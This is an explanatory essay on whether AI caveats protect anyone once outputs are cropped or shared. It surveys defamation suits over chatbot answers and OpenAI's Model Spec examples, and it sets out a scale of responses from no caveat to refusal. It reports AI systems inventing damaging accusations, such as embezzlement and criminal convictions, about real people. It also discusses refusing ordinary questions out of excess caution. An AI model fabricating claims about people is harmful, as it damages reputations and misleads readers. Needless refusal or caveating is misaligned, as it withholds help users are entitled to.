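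The hospital could have used the HTML attribute "data-nosnippet" to keep its list of prohibitions out of Google's answer box. But if a website applies the attribute only to a warning, the snippet can still show the advice without the warning. A shorter snippet also has less room for a caveat. Readers who click on a featured snippet may miss a warning at the top of the page, because Google takes them straight to the section it quoted. The attribute also doesn't affect screenshots or copied text. Rewriting each line of the hospital's list as a safe action would have helped with those too.

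## Does a lost caveat still protect the company, or the person a false claim is about?

A caveat can still protect the company that runs a model even when later readers don't see the caveat. People who sue over false AI statements about themselves usually sue for defamation, which roughly means telling somebody a false fact that damages another person's reputation. Telling one person is enough, so a court can judge a single chatbot conversation, and the caveats that count are the ones its user saw. Cropping them out of a screenshot later doesn't change what that user saw.

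The person suing also has to prove fault and, in many cases, harm, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In the United States, a private individual generally has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. So a caveat can help the company by making the statement sound less like a fact and by serving as evidence of care.

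### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

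Riehl had more reason to doubt the answer than most users. OpenAI's terms of use warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information". According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed. He had seen it invent things before, he had a copy of the real complaint, and he sat on the foundation's board. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

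The first of Cason's three reasons for her decision was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the person, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way.

The second reason was that Walters hadn't proved fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. In the ruling, which Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Cason replied that this would make developers liable for every mistake "no matter the care" they took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he hadn't challenged OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts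 to reduce errors as industry-leading.

The third reason was that Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that the answer had caused him no loss, and he hadn't asked for a retraction, which he needed to do before seeking punitive damages.

The disclaimers were important to the first reason and helped with the second. They had nothing to do with the third, damages, so Walters would have lost on that ground even if ChatGPT had never warned anyone. Goldman points out that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, but he thinks Walters's case was too weak to teach us much.

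The ruling also gives weak support for relying on a general notice alone, like the one that didn't change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice. The case before Cason also involved specific warnings from ChatGPT about this lawsuit, and a reader who already knew not to trust its answer.

Suppose Riehl had instead posted a screenshot of the accusation, without the warnings, to 10,000 followers. Cason's reasoning would still cover Riehl's own reading of the answer, but his followers would not have seen the warnings. It is unsettled whether OpenAI would be liable for the harm to Walters if they believed the accusation. An original speaker can sometimes be liable for repetition that was reasonably foreseeable, and a company that provides a share button can foresee that people will share. OpenAI could reply that Riehl chose to remove the warnings. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v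 OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects wider circulation and republication to be the real test for the courts.

### When more people see the false claim

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a much stronger case than Walters. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview showed people a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The overview cited several sources, none of which contained the claim. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google showed, even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that it was false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages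 at $110 million to $210 million.

Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, so it should only have to prove negligence. Its customers were ordinary people searching for a solar installer, with no special reason to distrust the answer. A caveat might not have saved the contract, because a homeowner who reads that an installer "may" be facing a lawsuit can choose another without deciding whether the claim is true.

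No court seems to have ruled on the merits of the case yet. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two AI companies. In his suit against Meta, he alleged that its AI falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol and to Holocaust denial, and that Meta failed to correct this after he complained several times. They settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Because they settled, the court did not rule on how much legal protection a disclaimer gives.

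His case against Google has gone further. Starbuck sued in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google doesn't argue that any of them are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person could have relied on the answers. Judge Adams refused in July (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

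Adams didn't decide that the warnings were inadequate. The judge objected that the court had no evidence of "what disclaimer was presented to whom", how prominent it was or what it said. Walters lost only after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the people who received a false statement believed it, so readers' scepticism may help Google less than it helped OpenAI.

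Excerpting would make that evidence harder to collect. Google may be able to show what its own page displayed on a given day, but it can't easily show what was left in a screenshot that one parent sent to another. Each cropped copy weakens the company's defence if it has to prove that every reader saw a warning, but not if it only has to prove that it warned the first user.

Starbuck also alleges that Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. If those letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible for the product ignored them, a general notice that AI makes mistakes would be a weak defense. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood.

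Two of Starbuck's allegations deserve little weight as evidence. He says Google's AI generated admissions that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had an engineered bias against people like him. A chatbot that invents convictions can also invent a user count or a confession. Adams accepted both allegations only as possible, as the rules require at this stage, and conceded that the theory of deliberate bias was "sensational". *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also highlights that word. The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence but doesn't find Google liable.

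### When losing the caveat is the defamation

In most of these cases, the AI allegedly made something up. Sergii Grybniak instead complains that the AI made a true story sound worse by leaving out the qualifications, which is much closer to what happens in an excerpt.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) explains that a court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations undecided, and that he then settled them "without admitting or denying" them. According to Grybniak, AI answers from Google and X said a federal court had found that he committed fraud or had held him responsible for deceiving people. He sued both companies, and by the blog's count these were the eighth and ninth American cases of this kind.

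A small change in wording turns "the SEC alleged fraud", which is true, into "a court found fraud", which appears to be false. A disclaimer at the bottom of the page wouldn't tell readers whether the fraud was alleged or found by a court, but the word "alleged" would. Courts have plenty of experience with this question because newspapers often face similar lawsuits for overstating the contents of a document. Overstatement may also become a common complaint about AI summaries, since models often made scientific claims sound more certain when they rewrote them.

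### German courts and general awareness of AI errors

The clearest rejection of a company's appeal to general warnings comes from Germany, where in May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes how the overview wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The judges treated the text as Google's own content, so the company couldn't use the legal protections for ordinary search results.

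Google argued that users could check the linked sources and already knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this argument, calling the overview "a self-contained statement" and finding that it contained no warning that its content might be unreliable. The court was ruling on what people supposedly know in general, and it might have taken a different view of a prominent, specific caveat inside the overview.

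According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges were also concerned that people harmed by machine-generated falsehoods would otherwise have no legal remedy. The remedy in this case was an interim order to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order doesn't remove screenshots people have already taken.

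Google said it would appeal. Other German courts have ruled similarly, and the Oxford Law Blogs post on the Munich case lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg case over the chatbot Grok's false public statement that an association received government funding. But German law isn't settled. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that a Berlin court ruled on AI search answers only days after the Munich decision, and the law firm SKW Schwarz describes two recent German decisions, including Munich's, as taking different approaches.

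In England, someone in Walters's position would probably lose too, though perhaps for a different reason. A claimant there has to show serious harm to their reputation, and Tedone thinks this would be difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement. Serious harm would be much easier to show if a screenshot convinced thousands of people. Tedone also suggests that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more.

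### Who is liable for repeating the claim?

Someone who repeats a defamatory statement can generally be liable for it as if they had made it up. Naming the source isn't a defence in itself, so adding "ChatGPT says" doesn't make an accusation safe to post. Quinn Emanuel warns that anyone who republishes an AI-generated falsehood may face a claim.

Suppose a chatbot writes that a named teacher was once suspended, and adds that it couldn't confirm this. A parent takes a screenshot, crops out the second sentence and posts the rest in the school's group chat. The caveat that might help the company in court could count against the parent. It shows that the parent had a reason to doubt the claim, and cropping it out suggests they didn't want others to doubt it. Quinn Emanuel notes that a chat history can show the prompts, the answers and what the user did next, which could make it easier to prove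 fault against a user than against an AI company.

A second parent who forwards the screenshot never saw the caveat, so they are harder to blame, although a court might still think it careless to pass on a serious accusation without checking it. The caveat can therefore affect who is liable even when readers no longer see it, and the person who removed it is usually most at risk.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites and their users from liability for content that somebody else provided, so a person who forwards another user's post is often immune. Whether AI output counts as somebody else's content is unsettled. Editing can also end the immunity. In a 2008 case involving Roommates.com, a federal appeals court said that a website operator who removed the "not" from a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork" would be responsible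 for the resulting libel. By the same logic, cutting "I couldn't confirm this" from an AI answer should be riskier than forwarding the whole answer.

Keeping the caveat isn't a complete defence either. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". A rumour hedged that way can still do plenty of damage. But a specific caveat gives readers a fairer picture than a cropped accusation, and it's better evidence that the person sharing the claim took some care.

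### Is a disclaimer fair to people who never saw it?

Disclaimers have a reasonable role between a company and its users. A user chose the tool, can read the warning and can often check the answer, as Riehl did. If companies had to pay for every false sentence, however careful they had been, they might refuse to answer any questions about named people, and users would lose many accurate answers.

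The teacher, by contrast, didn't choose the tool, never agreed to its terms and couldn't have checked the answer before other people read it. If a notice to the user is enough to protect the company, the teacher bears the harm from an error that only the company or the user could have prevented. Labelling laws don't solve this problem, since readers who know that AI wrote an accusation still don't know whether it's true.

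It seems fairest to let a disclaimer limit what users can claim for relying on an answer, but to give it much less weight when a third party sues. A warning about the specific statement should count for more than a notice that appears beside every answer. Neither should excuse a company that keeps repeating a specific falsehood after someone has pointed it out. No court has adopted this approach as a general rule, and American judges in particular may put more weight on proof of fault. Suing is also expensive, so many people in the teacher's position would never get a ruling.

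The table assumes that the caveat was attached to the original answer and that the excerpt leaves it out.

| Party | Before excerpting | After excerpting |
|---|---|---|
| User | Partly, if they notice it and it's specific enough to act on | As before, but it may count against them if they cropped it out |
| Downstream reader | It could, if they saw the whole answer | No |
| Person the claim is about | Partly, if it makes readers doubt the claim, but it can also weaken a lawsuit against the company | No, though they may have a stronger claim against whoever removed it |
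| Company | Often in the United States, if the user saw it; less clearly in Germany | Probably still for the first user's reading; unsettled for everyone else's |

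## When is an attached caveat not enough, and what should a model do then?

A court may decide that a company warned its user well enough, but that does nothing for the people who saw only a cropped screenshot. With some content, the model arguably should have written something different in the first place. The argument runs as follows:

1. The output would do serious harm if people read it without its caveat.
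2. People will probably read it that way.
3. The developer or the model can foresee this.
4. Therefore the caveat doesn't make the output acceptable, and the model should change the content or withhold it.

The argument needs the further premise that the harm avoided is greater than the value lost by changing or withholding the content. Dosing information that could hurt a stranger who sees it without the caveat may be what the user needs tonight. The severity and probability of the harm also have to be considered together, because a small chance of a death can matter more than a near certainty of mild confusion.

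OpenAI has accepted a similar conclusion for at least one kind of content. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes the example of a user who wants a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the terrorist group ISIS (OpenAI, 2025). One sample reply condemns the group, declines to endorse it and then supplies the pamphlet. OpenAI rejects this reply because the content is "disallowed, even with a disclaimer". It doesn't mention excerpting as a reason, but people hand out pamphlets, and anyone handing out this one would leave out the disclaimer. The approved reply explains how such propaganda works, describes the warning signs of recruitment and suggests counter-messages.

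### Most outputs never leave the chat

Most chatbot outputs are unlikely to be read without their caveats, because people don't usually publish the answers to questions like how long to boil an egg. But someone who asks for a tweet, a leaflet or a campaign speech intends other people to see it.

For everything in between, a rough estimate helps:

expected harm per answer = chance of sharing × viewers per share × fraction who see no caveat × fraction misled × harm to each

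Suppose people share one in 100 answers about a medicine dose, each with 20 others. If 80% of those viewers see no caveat, and one in 100 of those who miss it takes a wrong dose, the average answer causes 0.0016 wrong doses (0.01 × 20 × 0.8 × 0.01). Now suppose people share half of all fake disaster photographs, each with 10,000 viewers. If 80% see no label, and a fifth of those believe the picture, the average picture misleads 800 people (0.5 × 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.2). These numbers are invented, but no plausible adjustment would make the two results similar.

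At that rate, a million dose answers would cause 1,600 wrong doses, but they would also help users who might otherwise have guessed. If they prevent more than 1,600 wrong doses, the model should keep giving such answers and improve the wording. The fake photograph has no comparable benefit for the people it misleads.

### How much can a model foresee?

A model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A model can't tell which of a thousand answers about doses someone will photograph and send to a relative.

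A developer can study what people tend to share and set a default for each type of answer, without knowing which particular answer will be shared. The model can adjust the default when the conversation contains a clue, such as a request for something "short enough to post". OpenAI's revised Spec, published on 29 October 2026, counts "the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions" as part of minimising harm, in the words of Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When a user has asked for a post, a misleading repost is a fairly foreseeable consequence.

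The model can also ask whether the text is for a slide or a leaflet, so that it can put the warning in the right place. Under the 2025 rules, it should never question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, but this question has a different purpose. Users have little reason to lie, because the model won't refuse to help based on their answer.

### Does the person who crops bear the blame?

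Someone who cuts off a warning to deceive others deserves most of the blame. OpenAI's 2025 rules leave some misuse, such as spam and scams, mainly to measures outside the model, because these violations "are about how content is used after it is generated". That makes sense for scams, since a model may have no way to tell a fraudulent invoice from an honest one that looks the same.

Monitoring accounts and banning offenders works less well for careless sharing. A man who forwards the first sentence of an answer about dosage to his sister hasn't broken any policy, so those measures wouldn't help her. His carelessness doesn't excuse everyone else, either. A toolmaker that prints its only safety warning on the packaging can predict that most buyers will throw the warning away.

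### Is the material available anyway?

Withholding content does little good if people can easily find it elsewhere. In a 2025 document, OpenAI used this reasoning to let models translate, summarise or reformat some restricted text that a user supplies. The user already has the text, so the extra risk is minimal, provided the model doesn't add or refine dangerous details. But the same document forbids giving out private information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online".

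These rules are compatible if the test is how much the model's version adds. A translation adds little for someone who has the original, while collecting a private person's scattered details in one place can add a lot. By this test, the objection that the content is available elsewhere is strong for a dose printed on every packet and weak for fabrications, because an invented quotation doesn't exist until someone writes it. Another chatbot might agree to write it, but that doesn't justify doing so, since every company could make the same excuse.

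### Which excerpt should count?

If every output had to be acceptable even in its worst possible excerpt, a model could write almost nothing. Even "The minister did not take a bribe" can be cut to "take a bribe". Satire, fiction, debate practice and frank medical information would all fail that test.

The argument is more reasonable if the model considers the excerpt that a careless but honest person would probably take, usually the answer or the punchline. A practice speech in favour of school uniforms passes this test because, at worst, a stranger reads a one-sided opinion. Frank medical information often passes too. For example, if someone asks which drugs are dangerous to combine, the likely excerpt is itself a warning.

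In its examples, OpenAI seems to judge the whole answer instead. In one, a user asks for a sample of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved and rejected replies quote the same antisemitic sentence, but only the approved one identifies it as propaganda and criticises it. If both replies were cropped to that sentence, they would look the same. OpenAI's choice is still defensible, because students need to recognise such language and the sentence circulated long before chatbots.

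### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 examples are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking, though some details may have changed.

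OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb was that a model should express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. OpenAI also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, removing a hedge makes a wrong answer worse, although it improves a right one.

As an invented example, suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points to a reader without a hedge and 8 with one, a wrong answer is worth −20 without a hedge and −5 with one, and no answer is worth 0. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the hedged answer is worth 2.8 points on average (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 5), and the same answer without the hedge is worth −2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). The user gains from asking, but anyone who sees only the unhedged excerpt would be better off with no answer, and two such readers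 together lose more than the user gains.

With these scores, a hedged answer is worth giving if it has at least a 38% chance of being right, but an answer that has lost its hedge needs at least a 67% chance. Between those figures, the answer does more good than harm only if the hedge stays attached. A model whose chance of being right falls in that range should try to become more certain before it answers, for example by searching for better information. It can also leave out the doubtful part, since OpenAI's 2025 rules call for omitting uncertain details that aren't essential.

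OpenAI also discourages needless caveats. When a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved answer is simply "Yes, of course they should!" When someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI rejects a reply that opens with ethical questions.

For medical, legal and financial questions, though, the 2025 version asks for a concise disclaimer, a recommendation to see a professional, or both. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The rejected reply is "You have orthostatic hypotension." The approved reply says that dizziness can have many causes, describes orthostatic hypotension as the typical one, and ends by explaining when to see a doctor. If someone cropped off the ending, the answer would still be reasonably careful.

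OpenAI's rules on persuasive writing are fairly permissive. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the revised Spec, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In the 2025 version, a model asked to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys does so without a caveat. Asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader, it also complies, but its opening sentence mentions the deaths of millions. That caveat is hard to remove from the opening, but the numbered points that follow, beginning with industrialisation, could circulate without it. OpenAI also allows political speeches for a broad audience but forbids messages that exploit the fears of a particular person or group.

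The 2025 version recognises that content can leave the conversation. It warns about errors such as wrong medication doses and damaging falsehoods about a person that "may get amplified through social media". But most of the remedies it lists there, such as avoiding mistakes, expressing uncertainty and informing the user, depend on accuracy or on what the user sees, and none concerns keeping a caveat with the content.

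In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for fake government statistics for a satirical article, and the approved reply attributes an unemployment rate of 2.3% to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI's reason is that "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". The user knows the statistic is fake, but someone who reads only the sentence containing it might expect it to be true.

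Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent document. An approach based on character would presumably rely more on Claude to consider later readers without being told to. Rules are easier to check, but they help less in situations nobody wrote an example for. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have "overdetermined answers", which teach little about difficult cases. Excerpting produces many difficult cases, because the same sentence can be fine for the user and harmful to a stranger who reads only the excerpt.

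Written guidance also matters only as far as models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, using the developers' own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec.

Compliance is especially hard to judge when it depends on a disclaimer. The clinicians who graded crisis conversations for Rein and colleagues agreed only weakly on whether answers met the disclaimer criterion. If experts can't agree on that when they can see the whole answer, a rule that permits sensitive answers if they include a disclaimer will give uneven results even before anyone excerpts them.

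### From no caveat to refusal

A model has roughly five options, and it should usually choose the mildest one that leaves the likely excerpt acceptable.

A model can leave out the caveat when the content is safe and clear on its own. An attached caveat is enough when losing it would do little harm, as with a note that a practice debate speech argues only one side. A built-in caveat works when the content is useful within a limit that can be stated in the same sentence.

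If no wording makes the likely excerpt safe, the model can change the content itself by replacing a real name with an invented one, leaving out a number, or turning a photograph into a drawing. Refusal makes sense when every version that would satisfy the user would also cause the harm. Even then, the model can often help with the purpose behind the request, as in the reply about ISIS propaganda.

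The table applies these options to five requests. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Request | Chance of sharing | Harm if read without a caveat | Default response | What would call for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute for buttermilk in pancakes | Low | Disappointing pancakes | No caveat | The food is for storage, or someone has an allergy |
| A dose of a common painkiller | Low to moderate | Illness, occasionally death | Built-in caveat | The safe dose depends on weight or test results |
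| A satirical article about an invented politician | High | Usually brief confusion | Built-in caveat | It includes believable voting dates or health advice |
| An invented quotation from a real politician | High if meant for posting | Damage to a reputation, misled voters | Altered content | The quotation is believable and an election is near |
| A photorealistic image of a bridge collapse that never happened in a real city | High | Panic, wasted emergency calls | Altered content | The user wants it to pass as news, or a real emergency is under way |

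#### The recipe

Milk with a little lemon juice can replace buttermilk, and nobody needs a warning about it. Replacing vinegar with water in pickles is riskier because acid stops dangerous bacteria from growing in jars kept on a shelf. A model could include the limit in the instruction itself by writing "in pickles that you keep in the fridge and eat this week". If the user wants to store the jars for months, the model should give a tested recipe instead of a substitution.

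#### The medicine dose

Suppose a children's medicine is dosed at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A 30 kg child should get 300 mg, but for a 10 kg toddler that would be three times the right dose. "A child who weighs 30 kg can take 300 mg" is much safer to forward than "Give 300 mg", even if the second answer comes with a long disclaimer.

People could reasonably disagree about whether a model should give the dose of a medicine when the margin between a helpful dose and a harmful one is narrow. A cautious doctor might want the model to leave out the number and send the parent to a pharmacist. But a parent with a feverish child at two in the morning may have no pharmacist to call, and might guess or use a less reliable website. The answer depends partly on how many parents can reach a pharmacist, which a developer could study. It also depends on a value judgment about how much weight to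 give the user's need against the risk to a stranger.

#### The satirical article

As in the kettle article, the absurdity has to continue throughout. An invented politician has no reputation to damage, but the model should avoid using a real politician's name. Writers can reasonably say they aren't responsible for readers who miss the joke if the only result is that someone believes in a tax on kettles. But if the joke includes a false date for a real election, a reader who believes it could miss the chance to vote, so the same defence is a bad one. The model can keep the deadpan tone and move the election to an invented country.

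#### The invented quotation

Readers take quotation marks to mean that the politician used these words, and a note that the quotation is fake would normally be outside the marks, where an excerpt can omit it. The experiment with the Pelosi deepfake suggests that even a note that stayed attached might not fully protect the politician. The model could instead give the line to an invented politician, or summarise the real one's position from public statements.

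A model should still be willing to parody powerful people by name. Such mockery is an old and valuable part of politics, and refusing all of it would protect the people who least need protection. An obviously ridiculous quotation, such as a president's promise to move the moon closer for better tides, should be acceptable. So should dialogue in a play, if the format makes it clear that an actor would speak the lines. The hardest request is for a believable quotation from a real politician for a private debate class. Using an invented senator seems better, because the lesson would be the same and the class would lose very little, though some teachers might accept the small risk that a student posts the real politician's version.

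#### The disaster image

Neither a platform's AI label nor an invisible watermark is likely to warn a frightened person who sees the picture in a group chat. Moving the collapse to an invented city removes most of the danger, though viewers might still mistake it for a real place. A drawing would work better for a children's book, and large text across the middle of the picture would suit a training poster.

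Film-makers and emergency planners have a better reason to want a realistic image. A planner may need staff to recognise their own bridge, and a drawing might not prepare them for what they would see. Someone who cares more about preparedness could allow the picture with "TRAINING EXERCISE" across the wreckage, while someone more worried about panic would still refuse because editing tools can remove the words. One compromise is to offer unmarked realistic images only through professional services that check who their customers are. The company has to make that decision, because a model in an ordinary chat can't verify that the user is an emergency planner.
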